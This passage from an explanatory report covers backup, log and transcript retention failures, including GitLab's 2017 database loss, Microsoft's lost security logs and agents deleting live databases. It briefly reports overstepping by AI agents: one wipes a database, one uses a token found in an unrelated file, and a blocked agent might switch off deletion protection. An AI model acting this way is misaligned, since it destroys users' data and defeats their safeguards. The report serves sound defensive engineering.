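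Suspending an account can make copies inaccessible without deleting them. On May 19, 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, an automated system at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's own account. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) shows that Google restored access to the account 19 minutes after Railway's first alarm. But the last disks took another 85 minutes to return, the network took more than three hours, and the outage lasted about eight hours in total. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) reported on it.

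Some of Railway's customers had programs on AWS or on Railway's own machines. These kept running, but nobody could reach them once Railway's network equipment lost the routes to them, which came from a service hosted at Google. A second cloud would therefore have given little protection to a customer who could reach it only through Railway. If the small company keeps backups elsewhere, it should be able to log in and download them while its main provider is completely unavailable.

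### The fire in Daejeon

On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a server room at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon. A worker was moving the batteries to the basement to separate them from the computers. The fire stopped all 709 government systems there, and full recovery took 95 days, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by the country's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

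The largest permanent loss in the fire was G-Drive, an online drive where officials kept their work files. About 125,000 people used it, and it held 858 terabytes, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. A ministry official explained that G-Drive was large, slow storage and, unlike the other systems, had no backup. Officials also stored documents in a separate approval system, so most final reports probably survived, while drafts and notes did not. The Ministry of Personnel Management had reportedly kept all its work on G-Drive and not on its own computers.

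The fire destroyed 96 systems, 95 of which had backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that none of the 96 had a standby server elsewhere that could take over. Of the 647 systems that officials counted at the time, 28 had such a server and 352, or 54 percent, had remote backups. By the morning of October 2, only 110 of the 647 were running again. An official at the agency told the committee that restoring backups by hand and buying new equipment took up much of the recovery time. A recovery center in Gongju was due to open the following month, but Asia Business Daily reports that it could not have helped even if it had been open.

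The committee's report distinguishes making a backup from storing it at a remote site, and says a system needs both even if it has a standby server. The government has since made both compulsory, according to *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다* (한, 2026), an article in the Korean edition of ZDNet. The government also plans to copy data from 121 Daejeon systems to Gongju in real time by mid-2027. The copies should protect the data against another fire but, like any replica, not against a mistaken deletion.

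### Separate accounts and authority to delete

A backup is safer in an account that the people and programs running the live system cannot control. The small company could open a second account, perhaps with another provider, and have a program there copy the database every night. The program would need permission to read the live database, but nothing in the main account could change the backups. An agent with full control of the main account could then delete the database but not its copies.

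If the main account sends the backups to the second account, rather than the second account fetching them, the main account must hold a credential for the second. That credential should allow it to add new files but not to delete or replace old ones. Permission to write is often enough to overwrite a file of the same name, so a faulty job could replace fourteen good backups with fourteen empty ones without deleting anything.

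Backups in a separate account can still be lost along with the original. The PocketOS agent used a token it found in an unrelated file, and an agent on an administrator's laptop might find the keys to both accounts. The two accounts may also share a login service, an encryption key or a credit card. A company can reduce the risk by keeping the second account's credentials off any machine where an agent runs and by requiring a second person to approve deletions there. Storing the credentials elsewhere slows restores, since someone has to find them in an emergency, and a company with only one administrator has no second person to ask.

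Grigorev has since given DataTalks.Club backups that Terraform does not manage, so another `terraform destroy` should not remove them. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, which blocks deletion of the database until someone switches the protection off. As Grigorev points out, anyone with sufficient permission can do that from the command line. An agent blocked this way while trying to finish a task might do it too. Grigorev has therefore stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and was considering a separate AWS account for the new website.

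### Write-once storage

Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. It applies the same idea as the self-securing devices that Strunk and colleagues proposed. Amazon's S3 storage service offers it as Object Lock, which has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still remove the lock, but in compliance mode nobody can remove or shorten it, including the account's owner.

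Versioning, which Grigorev turned on for the S3 backups, is weaker than compliance mode. When someone deletes a file in the ordinary way, S3 hides it behind a deletion marker and keeps the earlier version, but a user with the right permission can delete that version too. Versioning therefore protects against a careless command but, unlike compliance mode, not against an agent with that permission that sets out to remove everything.

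Closing an AWS account eventually deletes even files locked in compliance mode, so the authority to close the account should also be separate. A lock doesn't protect the encryption key either, and like a retention period, it may end before anyone notices the mistake.

Locks also keep files that were written by mistake. If an agent writes 5 terabytes of useless files into storage with a 60-day compliance lock, the company must pay about $230 to store them, at $23 per terabyte a month. As with the self-securing devices, the company cannot erase personal data before the lock expires. A shorter lock limits both problems but leaves less time to notice a mistake, so a company might try governance mode first and switch to compliance mode once it is sure how long the lock should last.

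A lock protects only the files that reach the storage. An agent that cannot delete backups may still be able to turn off the job that makes them, and the locked copies would then become more out of date until the last one expired.

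## Backups that stopped working or cannot be restored

A backup that is safe from deletion and months from expiry can still be useless if the job that makes it has stopped or the copy lacks something a restore needs. On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab accidentally deleted the main database of the company's code-hosting service. When the team looked for a backup, it found a problem with every backup method it had.

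### How GitLab lost its main database

GitLab.com ran on one main database server and one standby replica. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the trouble began that evening, when spam and a background job overloaded the database. The job was trying to remove a GitLab employee's account, which GitLab had accidentally scheduled for removal after a troll reported the employee for abuse.

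By about 11 p.m. UTC, the standby had fallen so far behind that the main server had removed log segments the standby still needed. GitLab kept no archive of the log, so the standby could not catch up. Engineers had to empty the standby and copy the whole database to it again.

The copying program seemed to hang. It was waiting for the main server to start sending data, which is normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's manual made this clear. One engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left files behind and decided to wipe the standby's database folder again. The engineer mistakenly ran the command on the main server, then stopped it within seconds. Only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained, according to the account GitLab (2017) published the next day.

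### The state of each protection

That first account counts five backup or replication techniques and concludes that none was "working reliably or set up in the first place".

Switching to the standby would normally have been the quickest way to recover, but the engineers had just emptied it. The standby's failure had also led to the deletion, since engineers were wiping database folders that night only because it had fallen behind.

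GitLab also had a job that exported the database every 24 hours with PostgreSQL's dump tool and uploaded the result to Amazon's S3 storage. The engineers found the storage empty. The job had been running version 9.2 of the tool on a 9.6 database, and the tool stops with an error when the major versions differ. GitLab's installation package chose the tool's version by looking for a file in the database's folder, and defaulted to 9.2 if it found none. The job ran on an application server, which had no database folder, so the package chose 9.2. On the database server it chose the right version, so checking the version there would not have revealed the problem.

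Each failed backup run sent an email, but the receiving mail server rejected these messages because they did not meet DMARC, a standard for detecting forged email. GitLab's staff therefore saw no failure messages, just as if every backup had worked.

GitLab normally deleted old dumps automatically, and one engineer suspected that this cleanup had removed the last good ones. If the small company's nightly job broke, its retention rule would likewise delete the last good copy two weeks later. Keeping the newest fourteen files, whatever their age, might not help either. Another GitLab engineer reported that the failing job seemed to produce files of only a few bytes, and fourteen of those would replace all fourteen good copies.

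GitLab rented servers from Microsoft's Azure, which offered daily snapshots of whole disks. GitLab had turned these on for the servers that held Git repositories but not for the database servers, because it assumed its other backup methods were sufficient. It also avoided relying on the snapshots because restoring one to a server in a different storage account could take days, and once took more than a week.

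That left the LVM snapshots, which GitLab made every 24 hours so that engineers could test changes on realistic data in staging, not for disaster recovery. The last scheduled snapshot was almost a day old, but an engineer had made another by hand at about 5:20 p.m. for an unrelated test of load balancing. GitLab restored its service from that one. Without that snapshot, it would have lost nearly four times as many hours of work.

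### Eighteen hours of copying

The snapshot's data was in staging, on cheap disks that Azure limited to about 60 megabits a second. Such disks are a sensible way to save money on a test system, but their speed determined how long the whole service stayed down. GitLab could not move the data to faster disks first. Copying 300 gigabytes at that speed takes at least 11 hours, and GitLab needed about 18.

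The copy was also missing users' webhooks, which are automatic messages that GitLab sends to other systems when something changes in a project. The process that loaded data into staging removed them so that tests would not send real messages. Engineers had to extract the webhooks from the original snapshot and restore them separately. They also raised every ID counter by 100,000 so that new items would not reuse the numbers of lost ones. Otherwise, an old link might have led to someone else's issue.

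GitLab.com came back online shortly after 6 p.m. UTC on February 1. GitLab estimated that it had lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and about 700 user accounts, all from a period of about six hours after the snapshot. The Git repositories were on other servers and survived. GitLab used them to recreate the missing projects in basic form, without their issues or proposed code changes.

GitLab found that nobody had regularly tested its backup procedure because nobody was responsible for it. It planned to put someone in charge of data durability and to automate restore tests. It chose to focus on recovery rather than on blocking dangerous commands, because a safer delete command would not protect against a corrupted disk. That reasoning is fair for engineers, who make many kinds of mistake, but it is a weaker argument for letting an agent run such commands freely, since GitLab's own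 recovery depended on a snapshot that happened to exist.

### Common backup faults

GitLab's dumps failed because of a version mismatch, but backups fail in other ways too. The table lists six common faults. A schema is the structure of a database: its tables, their columns and the rules that connect them.

| Fault | Example | Why people may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| The job stops | Someone upgrades the database but not the export tool | Older copies remain in storage for a while |
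| The alarm fails too | A mail server rejects the failure message | Silence looks the same as success |
| The copy is incomplete | Nobody adds a new folder to the list of things to copy | The job finishes and reports success |
| The software or schema has moved on | The current program needs a column that last year's copy lacks | The copy was good when the job made it |
| The key is lost | The only person with the key leaves the company | The job can often encrypt new copies without the key that decrypts them |
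| The restore is too slow | The data has grown tenfold since anyone last restored it | Backups run at night, when nobody is waiting for them |

If a backup job sends an alert only when it fails, nobody will know about the failure if the alert isn't delivered. It is safer to have a separate system that alerts someone unless it receives a message after each successful backup. At the small company, where the job starts at 2:00, this system might raise the alarm if no message has arrived by 4:00. A mail fault like GitLab's would then trigger the alarm instead of blocking it. The system can still miss a failed backup, because a job that has written an almost empty file may report success.

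Incomplete copies are hard to spot because most of the data is there. ReviveDB (2026), a commercial service that backs up Supabase databases, points out that a restore can lose a constraint or an access policy without changing the row count. A constraint might require every payment to belong to an existing order, and an access policy might let each customer see only their own payments. If the small company restored every row of its payments table but not that policy, customers could read one another's payments, and the repair would have caused a leak that nobody could undo. Access policies can also make the backup itself incomplete, because a backup program that logs in under a restricted account may, depending on its settings, copy only the rows that account can see.

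The longer a backup is kept, the more likely it is that the software or schema has changed since it was made. A copy of PostgreSQL's files works only with the same major version of PostgreSQL, so after an upgrade the company needs the old version to read its old copies. Dumps are easier to load into a newer version, but the restored tables still have the columns they had when the dump was made. If the company has since added a currency column to its payments table, someone must work out the currency of each old payment before the current website can use the data.

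Lost keys are a particular risk with public-key encryption, which uses one key to encrypt and another to decrypt. A backup job needs only the encryption key, so if the decryption key is lost, the job can keep making unreadable backups every night for years.

Restores gradually slow down as data grows. If the small company's database took two hours to restore when it was 100 gigabytes and has since grown to a terabyte, the same equipment would need about 20 hours. A recovery plan that still listed two hours would be wrong even though nothing had broken.

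### Why several methods can fail together

Several backup methods can fail at the same time, just as copies in one account or building can be lost together. If the small company makes its dumps, file copies and log archive through a single database account, all three can stop on the night an administrator changes that account's password. One method can also depend on another. After the outage, GitLab ran its dumps on a standby to spare the main server. It suspended the dumps while it rebuilt its standbys, so the newest one was three days old when GitLab published its postmortem ten days after the outage. A public dashboard showed the delay.

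A broken protection may also make the mistake itself more likely. People are most likely to delete the wrong database while they are repairing something, and that may be one of the protections. GitLab's standby was therefore especially likely to be missing when somebody needed it.

Having several methods can also make people careless about each of them. GitLab left disk snapshots off because it trusted its other methods, though it had not tested its dumps regularly. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each method has a 3 percent chance of breaking unnoticed in any month and stays broken until someone tests it. After two years without a test, the chance that a given method is broken is

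1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%.

If the methods break independently, two are both broken 27 percent of the time, and five are all broken almost 4 percent of the time. A single method that someone tests and repairs every month never has more than a 3 percent chance of being broken. By this measure, one tested backup is slightly better than five neglected ones, even if the five share no faults. Keeping more than one copy is still wise, because a tested backup can be deleted along with the original.

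An agent that checks for protections before a risky command could make the same error as GitLab's staff. If it had read a list of GitLab's protections on the morning of January 31, it would have found a standby, nightly dumps and two kinds of snapshot, and might reasonably have reported that the database was well protected.

### The lost edit of *The Challenge*

In October 2026 the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, an American competition show, lost its finished edit. No backup was available, and the season was due to start on TV4 on November 22, according to Prada (2026) in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*. TV4 postponed the premiere until 2027 so that editors could cut every episode again.

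There are conflicting accounts of the deletion. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the whole project. On October 14, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported that TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but said it did not know of any AI involvement. TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that AI was responsible and said that a backup had failed. It remains unclear whether an agent was involved, because TV4 has a reputation to protect and Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, but a working backup would have saved the edit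 in either case.

The raw footage survived, so Lindqvist said the only loss was time. Aftonbladet's sources put it at many hundreds of days of work, presumably added up across the team. Editing programs usually store an edit as a fairly small file that lists which pieces of footage to show and when. With a usable copy of those files, the editors could probably have rebuilt the episodes from the footage much faster. A company that decides what to back up by size might protect the footage and overlook the edit files, which are small but take a lot of work to recreate.

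### A database that backups only partly restored

On July 28, 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal website, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The developer had connected the agent directly to the Supabase-hosted database and allowed it to run commands and repair the schema. The developer wrote on Reddit that the database was gone within ten minutes.

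The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's schema. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema. To work out what the schema should look like, Prisma may replay the project's past changes in a disposable "shadow database", which it wipes at the start of every run without asking for confirmation (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). The agent had given Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

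An approval rule that classified commands by name would probably have put this one in Waghmare and Sufi's class R0, which is for actions that change nothing. To detect the danger, the software would have had to compare the address in the command with the address of the live database.

Prisma dropped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated folder of past changes. The site lost its users, their reviews, almost 130 entries about software tools and 21 sets of comparison settings, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. Prisma did not recreate the tables for blog posts and API keys, even as empty tables, because the folder predated them. Rebuilding the database from that folder after any other accident would have left the same tables missing.

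The agent stopped and reported the damage within minutes, but the backups held only part of the data. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from the backups and other surviving data, but still had to rebuild and refill parts of the site. Antipov does not say what the backups lacked or how old they were. The project was not critical, but a business with the same gap in its backups could have permanently lost customer records.

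Madden, who leads engineering at Prisma, blames such losses on tools more than on agents. Prisma 8, the new version that Madden is promoting, compares schemas without connecting to any database, so it has no shadow database to confuse with the live one. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command, so the developer would still need a complete backup.

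### Surveys of failed restores

Published figures on how often restores fail come largely from companies that sell backup products. Apricorn, which makes encrypted storage drives, surveyed IT security decision makers in the UK and found that half had needed to recover data from a backup. Of those, 50 percent succeeded, 25 percent recovered only part of their data, and 8 percent failed because they lacked robust backup processes, according to Digitalisation World's *Half of IT decision makers have had to recover data from a backup*. These figures don't account for the remaining 17 percent.

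Veeam, a backup software company, surveyed more than 900 security leaders for its *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026). BriefGlance's *The Resilience Illusion* (2026) reports that 90 percent believed they could recover quickly from a cyber incident, but fewer than one in three victims of ransomware, which encrypts data so that attackers can demand payment, fully restored their data. Among organisations that had raised their security budgets, 40 percent reported full recovery, compared with 16 percent of those that had not, according to Channel Post MEA's *Veeam Reveals a Growing Gap Between Cyber Resilience Confidence and Actual Recovery Outcomes*. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the spending helped. Ransomware attackers also often try to destroy backups first, so their victims' recovery rates are a poor guide to recovery from ordinary mistakes.

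Arcserve's *Benchmark Data Resilience in 2026* (2026), from another backup vendor, reports that only 35.4 percent of respondents met their targets for data loss and recovery time in testing. Missing a target is a milder problem than losing data, since a restore that takes nine hours when the target is eight counts as a miss.

These surveys don't measure the chance that a particular restore will fail, because they count organisations or respondents rather than restores. Respondents might also remember one lost file better than a hundred they restored without trouble. Still, a third of Apricorn's respondents who needed their backups recovered only part of their data or none. Suppose a tenth of that share, or 3.3 percent, of an agent's mistakes could not be undone. If an undo takes an hour and a permanent loss wastes a thousand hours of work, as in the earlier example, a bad action would waste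 about 34 hours on average.

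## Logs that are missing when an action has to be traced

A backup preserves an earlier state, but someone still has to work out what to restore from it. Suppose the small company asks an agent to look for duplicate payments, and the agent wrongly marks 60 payments as refunded. Over the next two days, employees legitimately change 200 others. Comparing Tuesday's backup with the current table shows 260 changed payments, but not which 60 the agent changed. To reverse only the agent's changes, the company needs a log, a record of events in the order they happened.

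The order of the changes matters too, because copying back the old version of a row would erase any correction an employee had made since. The company also has to find later work that relied on the wrong data. A script may have emailed refund notices, and an accountant may have used the month's total in a tax return. The accountant only read the table, and databases usually log changes but not reads, so the company probably could not use the log to find the tax return.

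### Logs for replay and logs for investigation

PostgreSQL's write-ahead log exists for replay and doesn't record which person or program asked for each change. An audit log, which is meant for investigation, lists who gave which command and when, but it may not contain enough to repeat the command's effects. For example, a command to mark every payment from the last seven days as refunded changes different rows depending on when it runs.

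An audit log with missing entries still looks normal, so an investigator who finds no entry for a deletion may conclude that nobody deleted anything. By contrast, an administrator discovers a gap in a replay log when trying to restore, because the gap stops the replay.

### How log entries disappear

The simplest reason a log is missing is that it has expired. AWS automatically keeps a searchable history of the past 90 days of management events, such as creating or deleting a database, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*. This history doesn't cover changes to the rows inside a database, so it would include the deletion of DataTalks.Club's database but not the small company's dropped table.

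A log's contents can also depend on what the customer pays. Microsoft shows organisations their sign-in data for up to seven days, or 30 days with a paid licence for Entra, its identity service. In 2023, hackers stole more than 60,000 emails from the US State Department, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A federal agency discovered the intrusion in a log that Microsoft sold only with a more expensive service at the time, so customers without that service lacked the same evidence. After criticism, Microsoft opened these logs to federal agencies at every licence level and raised the default retention period from 90 to 180 days, according to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Microsoft also extended the free logging to its other customers.

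Some systems save money by sampling their logs, which means keeping only a fraction of the entries. If a system keeps one entry in 100 at random, a particular deletion has a 1 percent chance of appearing in the log. Sampling works well for measuring average speed but badly for tracing one mistake. It is safer to sample only the entries for reads and keep every entry that records a change.

Truncation cuts off the end of log entries that are too long. The older form of syslog, a common way of sending log messages between machines, allowed only 1,024 bytes per message. If a long deletion command ended with a condition limiting it to test data, truncation could remove that condition from the log and make the command look far more destructive than it was.

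An overloaded system may drop log entries. On November 6, 2019, Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, rejected 1 to 3 percent of the data its customers sent during four 20-minute periods. A slow memory leak had crashed all the receiving servers within minutes of each other. Honeycomb detected the problem within minutes but took several hours to find and fix the cause. Such losses are most likely when a system is already in trouble, so an agent that floods a service with requests may cause the service to drop the entries that would have identified the agent.

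### Microsoft's missing logs in September 2024

In September 2024, Microsoft lost security logs because some of the programs that gather log entries on each server stopped uploading them to a central platform and then overwrote the unsent entries. Microsoft calls these programs monitoring agents, but they are ordinary software.

Microsoft lost some customers' security logs after it changed its log collection service to fix a different problem. After the change, if the service told a collecting program to switch upload addresses several times in quick succession during an upload, parts of the program could end up waiting for each other indefinitely. The program kept saving new entries in a local cache, and restarting it let it upload whatever was still there. But the cache had a fixed size, so once it was full, each new entry overwrote the oldest, and Microsoft could not recover the overwritten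 entries, according to the incident review quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month*.

A server that writes 100 megabytes of log an hour into a 500-megabyte cache keeps the last five hours. Restarting the log collector every four hours would lose nothing, but a single restart after a day would save only the last five hours. The nineteen hours lost may well include the start of whatever someone later needs to investigate.

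The fault began at about 23:00 UTC on September 2. Microsoft detected it on September 5 and started restarting the affected programs or servers periodically, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. Its notice to customers gave September 2 to 19 as the affected period, as Business Insider's *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products* (2024) first reported. For some services the gaps lasted longer. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024) lists these periods:

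| Service | What it does | Period with incomplete logs |
|---|---|---|
| Entra | Manages sign-ins | September 5 to October 3 |
| Sentinel | Detects attacks | September 5 to October 3 |
| Azure Monitor | Collects logs and sends alerts | September 5 to October 3 |
| Azure Virtual Desktop | Provides remote desktops | September 14 to 29 |
| Azure Trusted Signing | Signs software | September 8 to 27 |
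| Azure Logic Apps | Runs automated tasks | September 8 to 20 |
| Azure Healthcare APIs | Exchange medical data | September 7 to 20 |
| Power Platform | Builds business applications | September 9 to 19 |

The services kept running, so customers saw no outage that would suggest a problem. Alerts that customers had built on the log data could also fail. Microsoft said it had contacted everyone affected, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers that had lost data and had not been contacted. The signing service underbilled customers because its records were incomplete.

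Microsoft stopped the fault by reversing a change to the service, and it planned to monitor the health of its logging platform and fix gaps in its tests. It told customers the incident was unrelated to any security compromise, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft fails to collect critical security logs, exposing customers to risks*. That statement concerns only the cause of the fault, so an intruder could still have been active in a customer's account during those weeks, and the customer may not have the sign-in records to find out.

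### Longer gaps in security logs

*New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a later fault at Microsoft. From February 17 to November 17, 2025, some sign-in events did not reach Defender for Cloud Apps, which customers use to spot suspicious sign-ins. Microsoft deployed a fix on November 30 but did not tell customers until March 16, 2026.

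Microsoft said it had not lost the data, because the original events had remained available in Entra. Office 365 for IT Pros advised customers to fill the gap from there if their retention periods still covered it. Most customers' retention periods probably didn't, because by March 16 the most recent of the missing events was 119 days old, and Entra shows at most 30 days of sign-ins. Even a 180-day audit log would have reached back only to mid-September, covering about two of the nine months. Customers who had exported their Entra sign-ins to longer-term storage could still check them.

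Some events are never logged, even though the documentation lists them. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test that Datadog, another monitoring company, ran in August 2025 on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They then waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of events. Four types were missing: changes to who can use an agent without signing in, changes to its conversation logging, sharing, and publication.

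Someone with permission to edit an agent could therefore have opened it to anonymous users, turned off its conversation logging and extracted its data without leaving a log entry. Microsoft fixed all four types of log entry by October, but in November Datadog found that the entries for sign-in settings and conversation logging were missing again. In March 2026 they still appeared only some of the time, and Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. One successful test of a log is therefore weak evidence that it will keep working.

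### How long intruders go undetected

The time intruders go undetected gives some idea of how far back logs must reach. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the cases that Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident investigation business, handled in 2025. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days when they were detected, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had been hired as IT workers under false identities. Some intruders who used a program called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for nearly 400 days.

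| Log | Default period | Longer than 14 days | Longer than 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra sign-ins, free | 7 days | No | No |
| Microsoft Entra sign-ins, paid | 30 days | Yes | No |
| AWS event history | 90 days | Yes | No |
| Microsoft audit log | 180 days | Yes | Yes |

A log that goes back further than the median length of an intrusion covers the start of at least half of them. None of these logs goes back 400 days, and a 90-day log would have lost the first ten months of an intrusion that long, including how the intruder got in. Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days. Investigators should also export the log as soon as they suspect an intrusion, before more entries expire.

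These figures are only a rough guide to mistakes by AI agents. Intruders try to hide, which should make them harder to find than an agent's mistakes. But ransomware attackers reveal themselves when they demand money, which lowers the overall median. Also, few companies have staff who search for an agent's old mistakes the way security teams search for intruders.

### How long agent records last

To trace an agent's mistake, an investigator would ideally have the whole session. The user's prompts show the task, the agent's tool calls show what it tried, and the results show what happened, such as how many rows changed. Any written reasoning may suggest why, but it is weak evidence, as the PocketOS agent's explanation was. If the agent wrote and ran a script, the call may contain only the script's file name, so the investigator also needs the script as it was when it ran.

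Many of these records last about a month. The periods below come from Anthropic's *Data usage* and from the API documentation of OpenAI.

| Record | Default period | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcripts on the user's machine | 30 days | A setting on that machine |
| Claude Code data at Anthropic, business customers | 30 days | An agreement for zero retention |
| Claude Code data at Anthropic, individual users | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows model training | The user's privacy setting |
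| OpenAI's logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days | Legal or safety needs, or an agreement that excludes content |
| Responses stored by OpenAI's main API | At least 30 days | Turning storage off |
| Data stored by OpenAI's agents API | Until deleted | The customer deleting it |

If people take 20 days on average to notice a mistake, as in the earlier illustration, they would notice about 22 percent of mistakes after a transcript kept for 30 days had expired. A company that keeps backups for 60 days could still restore its data on day 40, but might not be able to tell what the agent had changed.

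Users may not realise that Claude Code deletes its transcripts after 30 days by default. The developer Willison (2025) called this a "nasty default" and suggested setting the period to 99,999 days, or about 274 years. Even with that setting, an operator who discards a rented machine also discards the agent's local transcript, and an agent that can delete files on a laptop can usually delete its own transcripts too.

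An account's retention setting may not apply to its AI agents. Businesses on Claude's Enterprise plan can choose how long to keep chats and projects, with a minimum of 30 days, but Anthropic says this choice does not apply to Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud.

A customer also has no assurance of recovering an old session from a model provider's abuse logs. OpenAI keeps these logs to enforce its own rules, much as Railway keeps disaster backups for its own failures. If the agent used an outside tool, the data held there falls under the tool maker's retention policy. One session may therefore leave records with the user, the model provider and several other companies, and those records may expire at different times.

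### What a summary leaves out

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, many agent programs replace the older part with a summary, a step often called compaction. The agent can then continue working, but the model no longer receives the original text.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, warns that such condensing can remove the exact identifier or date that a later action needs. The summary may still do well on tests of how much it preserves overall. If the small company's agent condensed its work to "marked 60 duplicate payments as refunded", the summary would show how many payments to repair but not which ones. If asked for a list, the agent might search the table for refunded payments and include genuine refunds, or invent the missing payment numbers.

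A full transcript saved elsewhere preserves the details that compaction loses. But when a customer has turned storage off, OpenAI retains nothing from compaction on its servers, so the details survive only if the customer's own software saved them first. It is safest to record which rows changed at the time the agent changes them. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the explanation people use to judge a system may come from the system itself, which is another reason to have the database or other software record the changes.

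### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

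None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A company that builds a hiring agent on a service with 30-day records will need to keep its own logs for at least five months longer than the service does. The small company's agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act would not require it to log changes to the payments table. Even where the logging duties apply, they don't require enough detail to reverse an action. A log could list every decision a hiring agent made but omit the old values of the records the agent changed.

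### Privacy and records without content

An agent's transcript contains whatever the agent read, which may include customers' medical details, passwords or unpublished source code. Claude Code saves its local transcripts unencrypted, so an intruder on the machine could read them. The GDPR's duties to erase personal data cover logs as well as databases, and many businesses have promised customers that no outside company will keep their data.

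Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30-day data retention if they want to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic argues that it needs the data to detect attacks spread over many requests, and admits that it may lose business because of the rule. OpenAI agrees that some dangers appear only across several interactions, but still offers zero retention to approved customers.

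OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains how it plans to do both. The content stays on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's systems under encryption keys that only the customer controls. Automated software looks for misuse across related interactions and reports the category and severity of any alert to OpenAI's staff, but not the text. Both companies designed their policies to detect misuse, not to help customers undo mistakes. OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage for undoing mistakes because the customer holds the full record, provided the customer keeps it long enough.

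A company can also keep a shorter record for longer. For each action, it might save the time, the agent, the tool, the number of the affected row and whether the action succeeded, but not the prompt or the row's contents. At 200 bytes per entry, an agent that took 10,000 actions a day would produce only 730 megabytes a year. With this record, the small company could find the 60 payments and copy their old values from a backup. Once the last backup from before the mistake had expired, the company could still use the record to identify the damaged payments, but not to restore them.

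Row numbers and times can still be personal data if someone can link them to a customer. The short record also omits the text that might show why the agent acted, such as a malicious instruction in an email it had read. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving different people different views of one action, all linked by the same identifier. An affected customer might see only what the agent did to their own account, while an investigator could open the full transcript.

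Another option is to keep a hash, a short code calculated from a text. Even a small change to the text produces a different hash, so a company that deletes its copy of a prompt but keeps the hash can later check whether someone else's copy is genuine. Linking the hashes of successive log entries can help reveal whether any were removed. But nobody can rebuild a lost prompt from its hash alone, and anyone who has the hash can use it to test guesses at short or predictable text. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tried a billion a second would find the right one within ten seconds. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret, but anyone who checks the hash later will need the key too.

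## What agent checkpoints save and how long they last

Many agent programs save checkpoints automatically during a session. If the agent damages a file, the user can return to a checkpoint with a keypress or a short command, which is quicker than restoring a backup. Developers let agents edit files freely partly because this makes small mistakes easy to fix. But a checkpoint usually covers much less than the agent can change.

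### Conversation, files and the outside world

Undoing an agent's work can mean restoring its conversation, the files and programs on its machine, or things beyond that machine.

The conversation is the easiest part to restore. It is text that the program only adds to at the end, so returning to an earlier point means deleting everything after it. The model has no other record of the session and continues from there.

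Restoring a file requires a copy from before the change. Running programs are harder to restore because their state includes the contents of memory and open network connections, and the coding agents described below save only files. For systems outside the machine, such as other companies' databases, customers' inboxes and bank accounts, the agent's program usually has neither a copy of the earlier state nor the authority to restore it.

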